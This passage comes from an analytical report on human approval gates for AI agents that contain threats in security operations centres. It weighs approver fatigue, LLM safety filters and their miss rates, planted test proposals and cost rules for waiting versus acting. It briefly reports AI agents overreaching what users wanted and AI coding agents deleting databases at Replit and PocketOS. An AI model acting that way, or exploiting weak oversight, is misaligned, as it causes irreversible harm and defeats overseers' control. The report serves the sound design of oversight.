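Most blamed human factors more than the technology. Less experienced analysts trust suggestions more readily, and tired or rushed ones use them as a shortcut. Analysts also lose the habit of checking for themselves, and feel less responsible for a decision they share with an AI. One SOC manager said that when a tool works well for a while, people skip one review, then another, until the model is making more of the decisions without anybody noticing.

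These are perceptions, and the researchers' prepared list had already named over-reliance as a risk. But the manager's account fits the decline that Anthropic measured within a single session. It also suggests that approvers may become less careful over the course of a year, which short experiments can't detect.

As countermeasures, practitioners wanted experienced colleagues to check outputs, a second model to look for the first one's mistakes, better information about each company's systems, awareness training and clear policies. Some already had people check outputs, but several of the technical ideas were mostly not in use. For example, almost everyone mentioned having the model look up relevant company documents before it answers, but only one practitioner reported doing it.

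Giving the model better information could reduce the number of wrong proposals. Over-reliance wouldn't matter if the model never made mistakes, as one engineer argued, but no SOC has such a model. As mistakes become rarer, approvers may also get worse at spotting the rest. If better information halved the wrong proposals from four a day to two, but the catch rate fell from 60% to 20%, 1.6 wrong actions would still run each day.

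### Fewer requests

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats an approver's attention as limited. It compares a gate that sends a person five requests a day with one that sends five hundred. The second may be less safe than it sounds, because by the three-hundredth request the person may be approving everything out of habit. The example is an illustration rather than a measurement, though Anthropic's results are consistent with it.

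Sending analysts fewer requests lets some actions run without review, so the total number of wrong actions may rise. Suppose 150 of the company's 200 daily proposals concern laptops and 50 concern servers, with 2% of each wrong. A wrong laptop isolation costs €500 and a wrong server isolation costs €50,000. If analysts review only the server proposals, they might catch 80% of the wrong server proposals instead of 60%.

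| | Review everything | Review only servers |
|---|---|---|
| Review time per day | 10 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Wrong laptop isolations per day | 1.2 | 3 |
| Wrong server isolations per day | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average cost per day | €20,600 | €11,500 |

Twice as many wrong actions run, but their total cost is a little over half as much. The company would break even if the catch rate for servers rose only from 60% to about 62%. This result depends on wrong actions on laptops costing far less than wrong actions on servers, so it wouldn't hold for a company where wrongly isolating a laptop could stop a surgeon or a trader from working.

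How a company reduces approval requests matters as much as how many it removes. In the *User-Authored Permission Policies* experiment, some participants wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do. In the first sample of 94 people, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval (95% interval: 10 to 40 points). Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, but the full experiment had a similar result. People apparently find it hard to foresee what they will want to forbid.

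Users who are tired of approval requests may also write very broad rules. Anthropic found that about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created rules that let some commands run without approval. Most of these rules covered either every command or a programming language that can do nearly anything. A SOC should therefore not let the analysts who want the requests to stop write its standing approvals.

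Past approvals are weak evidence that an action is safe to automate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. The Security Autonomy Matrix lets a company relax approval after an accurate quarter. If "accurate" only means that analysts refused nothing, the company could relax approval because analysts weren't paying attention. Someone needs to check independently whether the isolated machines were compromised.

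Software can also screen requests so that a person sees only the doubtful ones. Anthropic's automatic filter is another language model, which judges an action from the user's messages and the agent's commands. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, it blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 89.6%. Testers might have been more alert if the filter had left them fewer requests to review, but Anthropic didn't test that arrangement.

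The filter did somewhat worse on real mistakes. Anthropic reports that it missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what a user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A SOC's AI often starts from an alert, not a user's request, so a similar filter would have even less to compare an action with. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

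### Rechecking a sample

The company can also ask a second analyst to recheck a random sample of decisions afterwards. This estimates how many mistakes are getting through, although it is too late to prevent the ones in the sample. With the same invented numbers, approvers accept about 188 proposals a day, including 1.6 wrong ones. A second analyst who rechecks 20 of them a day, which takes about an hour, will find a mistake roughly once every six days.

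After 30 days, the analyst would have rechecked 600 approvals and found about five mistakes. That count is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about half a wrong action a day to nearly four. A month is long enough to notice that approvers are failing badly, but not to tell whether they have become slightly better or worse.

Like a second approver, the second analyst should work from the original records. They can also use information that arrived later, such as a message from the payroll team about a new backup. They can recheck all 12 or so refusals, since refusing an isolation may have left an intruder on the network.

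### Planted test proposals

A SOC could measure attention more directly by planting deliberately wrong proposals, as Anthropic and Microsoft did in their experiments. The gate would show each one to the approver and discard it even if it was approved. Good tests resemble mistakes the AI actually makes, such as treating a nightly backup as data theft. An obviously wrong proposal, such as isolating every machine in the company, would mostly test whether the approver was reading proposals at all.

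Suppose approvers are tested once a day for 50 days and catch 60% of the wrong proposals. Their true catch rate is probably between 46% and 74%, which is more useful to know than any approval rate.

Tests may also make people more careful, but neither company's experiment was designed to find out. One planted mistake a day would raise the share of wrong proposals from 2% to only about 2.5%, so mistakes would still be rare. Analysts might pay more attention because they know somebody is measuring them, or they might dismiss a real attack as a test. The SOC can reduce that risk by revealing each test as soon as the approver answers and planting none during a serious incident.

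### Judging before seeing the AI's proposal

The remaining remedy is to have the approver decide before the software shows the AI's decision. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. Singh and colleagues add that it can make people rely on an AI too little.

Microsoft's experiment gives a rough idea of both effects, because the analysts without AI judged every email themselves. If the AI labels 100 emails harmless but 5 are malicious, then at the experiment's error rates, analysts who see the AI's labels would miss 2.3 of the 5 attacks and wrongly flag 13 harmless emails. Analysts working alone would miss only 0.9 attacks but wrongly flag 33 harmless emails.

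Judging alone would thus catch one or two more attacks but produce about 20 more false accusations. The two groups also saw the emails in different orders, so the AI's verdicts may not explain the whole difference. Under a cognitive forcing function, analysts would see the AI's verdict after judging alone. They could then correct some of their false accusations, though they might also abandon some correct answers.

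For the payroll server, the gate could first show the incident response lead the alert and the original network records, with options to isolate the server, block the outside address or wait. It would reveal that the AI proposes isolation only after the lead has chosen. If the lead also chose isolation, it goes ahead. Otherwise, the lead has to find out why the choices differ, perhaps by calling the person who runs the payroll system.

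This takes much longer than three minutes, so nobody could do it 200 times a day. It may be practical for the few proposals each day that concern important servers. It also works only if the approver hasn't already learned the AI's conclusion from the alert's title, a chat message or the colleague who woke them.

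## Whether waiting for approval costs more than it saves

One argument for acting without approval is that attackers spread from the first machine to others within minutes, while people often take longer to approve anything, especially at night. A SOC can also undo most containment, so isolating a healthy machine by mistake wastes only some working time. If the SOC waits, the company may lose its data, its backups and control of its logins. Slankamenac told IT-Online that early detection achieves very little if the response still has to wait for manual approval.

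The argument is sound for some machines, but the numbers behind it are weaker than they look.

### How fast attackers move

The usual measure of attackers' speed is breakout time, the time from an attacker's first access to a network until they move to another machine. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells endpoint security software, reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025 and a fastest time of 27 seconds. The company's average was 84 minutes in 2022, 62 in 2023 and 48 in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy*. ReliaQuest, another security vendor, found an average of 34 minutes among its customers in 2025, according to the magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*.

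Data theft usually takes longer. Palo Alto Networks examined more than 750 incidents and found that attackers in the fastest 25% of intrusions stole data within 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes a year earlier, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*.

All these figures come from vendors that sell faster response, and they cover only the incidents those vendors handled. An intrusion has a breakout time only if the intruder reaches a second machine, so the averages exclude intrusions that never spread.

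Some criminal groups break into a network and pass the access to another group, which may then deploy ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident response business Mandiant, reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection. *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) adds that hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations. The 22-second figure doesn't measure how quickly damage follows. In one of the hand-off cases, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity.

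Many intrusions are much slower. Mandiant's median time from break-in to discovery was 14 days, or about nine when organisations discovered the intrusion themselves. A 20-minute wait for approval adds little to nine days. But an alert may arrive just as the intruder starts copying data, as in the payroll case, and then those 20 minutes matter a lot. The SOC needs to know how long it has between the alert and the next harmful step, which none of these figures measures.

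Attacks by AI agents better indicate how little time defenders may have. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes a campaign that CrowdStrike traced against at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations. After defences blocked its first attempt in one network, the attacker's agent took 29 seconds to switch tactics and target the domain controller. Seventeen minutes later, it had extracted five credential hashes, which are scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack. If the SOC had proposed containment as soon as the first attempt was blocked, an approval that took 20 minutes would have come too late to prevent the extraction.

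CrowdStrike could observe this agent and those in three other campaigns because the attackers had left their tools in publicly readable folders. Four attackers who made this mistake are not a representative sample. Kutscher also writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches. According to Columbus, CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time, and the proposed replacements include timing each stage of an attack separately. Separate times would help a SOC more than breakout time in deciding how long an approval may take.

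### How long approval takes

ReliaQuest says its customers contain threats in four minutes on average with agentic AI, compared with 16 hours for manual response without automation. These figures compare two whole processes, so they don't show how much time approval adds. A manual responder has to notice the alert, collect the logs, reach a decision and carry it out. Slankamenac says collecting information alone can take most of an hour. An AI that investigates and then asks for approval saves that time while still leaving the decision to a person, but ReliaQuest's figures don't show how long that arrangement takes.

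If a proposal takes a few minutes to read, most of a long delay is spent waiting for somebody to look at it. SentinelOne notes, in an announcement carried by Help Net Security, that human response slows at night and at weekends while attacks don't. Its AI investigated more than 5,000 critical alerts in one weekend, each within minutes. SentinelOne's remedy is to let the AI act, but a night shift or an on-call phone would also shorten the wait.

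To estimate roughly how much a shorter wait could help, suppose that an intruder who has not yet broken out is equally likely to do so in any minute, and that breaking out takes 29 minutes on average. The chance that the intruder has broken out within *d* minutes is then 1 − e^(−d/29).

| Time until containment | Chance that the intruder has reached another machine |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 13% |
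| 10 minutes | 29% |
| 20 minutes | 50% |
| 1 hour | 87% |

Real intrusions won't follow this curve exactly, but if it is roughly right, cutting the delay from an hour to ten minutes helps much more than cutting it from ten minutes to four. A SOC with slow approvals could therefore get most of the benefit by making sure somebody answers quickly.

### When automated tools contain the wrong thing

Containment is sometimes harder to undo than people who favor acting at once assume. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software mistook svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, for a virus and quarantined it on Windows XP computers. Many of these computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection, so technicians often had to repair them in person. In January 2023, a faulty rule in Microsoft Defender deleted application shortcuts from the Start menus and taskbars of Windows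 computers. Microsoft withdrew the rule and published scripts to recreate some of the shortcuts.

In both cases, one faulty update affected many machines at once. Slankamenac suggests that a company might accept one or two percent of automatic actions being wrong, which is reasonable if the mistakes happen one at a time. But a bad rule or a new model version could produce a year's worth of mistakes in a morning, so disruption budgets like Agent-Lock's are useful even for actions that are easy to reverse.

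Neither case involved a language model. The AI agents that deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS did use language models, but they were writing software, not responding to attacks. These incidents can't be used to estimate an error rate for AI agents that isolate machines. Neither can SentinelOne's announcement, which omits how often customers have had to override the AI.

### A rule for deciding when to wait

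Waiting for approval prevents some wrongful actions but gives a real intruder more time. It pays when

(1 − p) × q × C > p × λ × d + cost of review

where

- p is the chance that the target is compromised
- q is the chance that the approver stops a wrongful action
- C is the cost of a wrongful action
- λ is the loss per minute while an intruder remains active
- d is the delay in minutes.

The left side is the expected saving, which occurs only if the target is healthy and the approver notices this. The right side is the expected loss to an intruder during the delay, plus the approver's time.

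The following example uses the invented values p = 0.9, q = 0.6, λ = $500 and d = 20. It leaves out the cost of review because a few minutes of an analyst's time makes little difference at this scale.

| | Server | Domain controller |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrongful isolation | $50,000 | $2 million |
| Expected saving from waiting | $3,000 | $120,000 |
| Expected loss from waiting | $9,000 | $9,000 |
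| Better choice | Isolate at once | Wait |

With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile if a wrongful isolation would cost more than $150,000. The company could also keep the approver for the server if it cut the approval time to about six and a half minutes or less. For the domain controller, waiting is worthwhile even if approval takes more than four hours.

Waiting is better for the server if the chance of compromise, p, is below 75%, and for the domain controller if p is below about 99.2%. Even a detector that is right 99% of the time, the accuracy Microsoft claims for its automatic containment, would fall just short of the threshold for isolating the domain controller immediately.

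But the example unrealistically uses the same loss per minute for both machines. An intruder who controls the domain controller can take over everybody's account. If the resulting loss is more than about $6,700 a minute, isolating the controller immediately is better. Few companies could say whether their loss would exceed that, so for a domain controller the rule is more useful for identifying what the decision depends on than for making it.

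### What the rule leaves out

Approvers sometimes refuse correct proposals. If they refuse 5% of them, and each refusal lets an attack do another $200,000 of damage, then with p at 0.9 the expected loss from waiting doubles, rising by $9,000. Action on the domain controller should still wait for approval, but the case for isolating the server at once becomes stronger.

The rule also depends on losses building up steadily, but an intruder may do little harm for 19 minutes and then reach the backups in the twentieth. Once they have copied the whole payroll database, further delay may add almost no harm. Isolating a machine may also fail to stop the loss if the intruder has a stolen account that works on other machines.

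Pressing an approver to answer faster reduces the delay, but it probably also reduces the chance that they notice a mistake. Attackers can also make wrongful actions more likely. If criminals learn that a SOC isolates servers automatically, they can plant evidence to make it isolate a healthy one. The harm from that isolation is then the purpose of the attack, and past accuracy is a poor guide to whether the next server flagged is compromised.

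The rule compares only isolating the machine now with isolating it after approval. Blocking one address or isolating the machine for a few minutes may be better than either.

### Automatic and human response in a simulation

Canale compared automatic response with human review in a simulated company of 200 people. The test included 73 attacks, and the detection software found 39 of them before any language model was involved. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under the other, the AI immediately isolated the user or machine if it judged an alert malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8, closed alerts it judged benign, and sent the rest to a person.

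| | A person reviews every alert | AI acts automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews per day | 76 | 6 |
| Wrongful actions per day | Not reported | 2 of 16 |

The automatic policy was faster but contained about half as many attacks (17 versus 32), probably mainly because it let the AI close alerts as well as act on them. In triage tests on the same data, models dismissed 31–44% of detected attacks. That amounts to 12 to 17 attacks, about the same as the gap of 15 between the policies.

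The two median times are hard to compare because they cover different sets of attacks. The 17 attacks that the AI contained may have been the most obvious ones.

A SOC could let the AI isolate machines without also letting it close alerts, so a person would still review every alert the AI hadn't acted on. If each action dealt with one alert, people would review about 60 alerts a day instead of 76. This might combine the AI's speed with the reviewers' wider coverage, but Canale didn't test it.

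His recommended detection system does limit which alerts the AI may close, because it sends the riskiest ones to analysts regardless of the model's verdict. Over three simulated periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts this way, and Google's Gemini 4 dismissed none of the other 25. In three further periods, it dismissed four attacks. These tests measured which attacks reached analysts, not how quickly anyone contained them.

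The simulated reviewers may have been unrealistically accurate. Canale draws their delay from a distribution based on working hours but mentions no chance of misjudging an alert. Human review would probably still contain more attacks than the AI if the reviewers made mistakes, because they would have had to miss 47% of the attacks they contained to fall to the AI's total of 17.

Reviewers' advantage over the AI on wrongful actions is much less certain. About 33 of the 76 daily alerts were false alarms. If reviewers wrongly acted on just over 6% of those, they would cause more than two wrongful actions a day, which is more than the AI causes. Analysts in Microsoft's phishing experiment misjudged harmless emails at a higher rate than that.

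The test also used a working-hours delay, so it is a poor guide to the payroll alert at 02:00. A real reviewer might be asleep, in which case approval would take longer than the median of 28.7 minutes.

Canale also tested a stricter automatic policy that required a confidence of 0.95. The AI then took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrongful. Compared with the first policy, this prevented about 0.7 wrongful actions a day but gave up about 1.3 correct ones, or nearly two for each wrongful action prevented.

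A much larger share of automatic actions would probably be wrong in a real company, because attacks would be rarer than the simulation's 49 or so a day. If they were a hundred times rarer and ordinary activity stayed the same, the AI would still take about two wrong actions a day, but only one correct action a week.

### Acting first and confirming within a time limit

Under provisional containment, the gate immediately isolates the machine and pages a person, who has a set time to confirm or reverse the isolation. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption already works partly like this, since its isolations expire and analysts can end them sooner.

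The benefit depends on how much harm a wrongful isolation does before somebody reverses it. Suppose a reviewer who spots the mistake does so within 20 minutes. Wrongly isolating the server then costs the company $1,000 instead of $50,000, because the pay run is still hours away. Wrongly isolating the domain controller costs $500,000 instead of $2 million, because people can't log in from the first minute. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected costs are as follows.

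| Policy | Server | Domain controller |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate without review | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| Wait 20 minutes for approval | $11,000 | $89,000 |
| Isolate at once, then review within 20 minutes | $2,060 | $110,000 |

Provisional containment is the cheapest policy for the server, but waiting is still cheaper for the domain controller. The earlier rule also applies here if C is the harm done before the reviewer can reverse the action, so waiting is again better when that harm exceeds $150,000.

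The calculation assumes that people catch as many mistakes after a server is isolated as before, which may not be true. Isolating a server can produce new evidence. If the suspicious transfer was a backup, for example, the backup software will report a failure and its owner may phone the SOC. But an analyst who finds a server already isolated may hesitate to release it, because any later attack would look like their fault.

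The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Releasing the server lets a real intruder back in, and an intruder who knows the time limit can wait for it to expire. Keeping the server isolated makes a provisional action permanent without anyone's approval. For the payroll server, a compromise would be to end the isolation after 30 minutes but keep blocking the outside address that was receiving the data. The pay run could then go ahead, provided it doesn't use that address.

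Provisional containment is unsuitable for the plant controller, because even a few minutes of isolation might be dangerous.

### Milder and earlier responses

A SOC can also restrict what a suspicious user or machine can do without cutting it off. In the webcast summarised by SC Media, Brostron suggested asking the user for an extra login check or putting the machine into a restricted "risk state" while an analyst investigates, instead of reducing privileges. His employer sells products that do this, so he isn't a neutral source, but the reasoning is sensible. An extra login check stops an intruder who has only a stolen password, and the account's owner can usually pass it in under a minute. The SOC can accept many more false alarms this way than if each one stopped somebody working.

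This works much less well for the service account in the payroll case. A program can't pick up a phone or touch a security key, so requiring an extra login check would have the same effect as disabling the account. Reducing the account's privileges could help, but only if somebody knows which ones the payroll program needs. Neither measure would necessarily stop a transfer already under way.

Companies can also set up restrictions before an incident that slow attackers down. Brostron recommends stopping web browsers from launching PowerShell, and he and the webcast's host, Adrian Sanabria, recommend stopping Microsoft Office programs from opening a command shell. Attackers often use these functions, which few employees need. Each restriction gives an approver more time because the intruder has to find another way to spread.

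Kutscher advises SOCs to treat routine malware alerts as urgent and deal with them before a second group starts working in the network. Acting this early also helps because the intruder may control only one laptop. Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500, an intruder on it causes losses of $50 a minute, and the delay and the approver's chance of spotting a mistake are the same as before. Waiting then saves money on average only if the chance of compromise is below about 23%, compared with 75% for the server.

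A SOC could therefore justify isolating laptops automatically on fairly weak evidence. But if it isolated every laptop with a 30% chance of compromise, seven in ten isolations would be wrong, and employees would soon lose patience. It would be better to start with an extra login check in doubtful cases and isolate laptops automatically when the evidence is strong.
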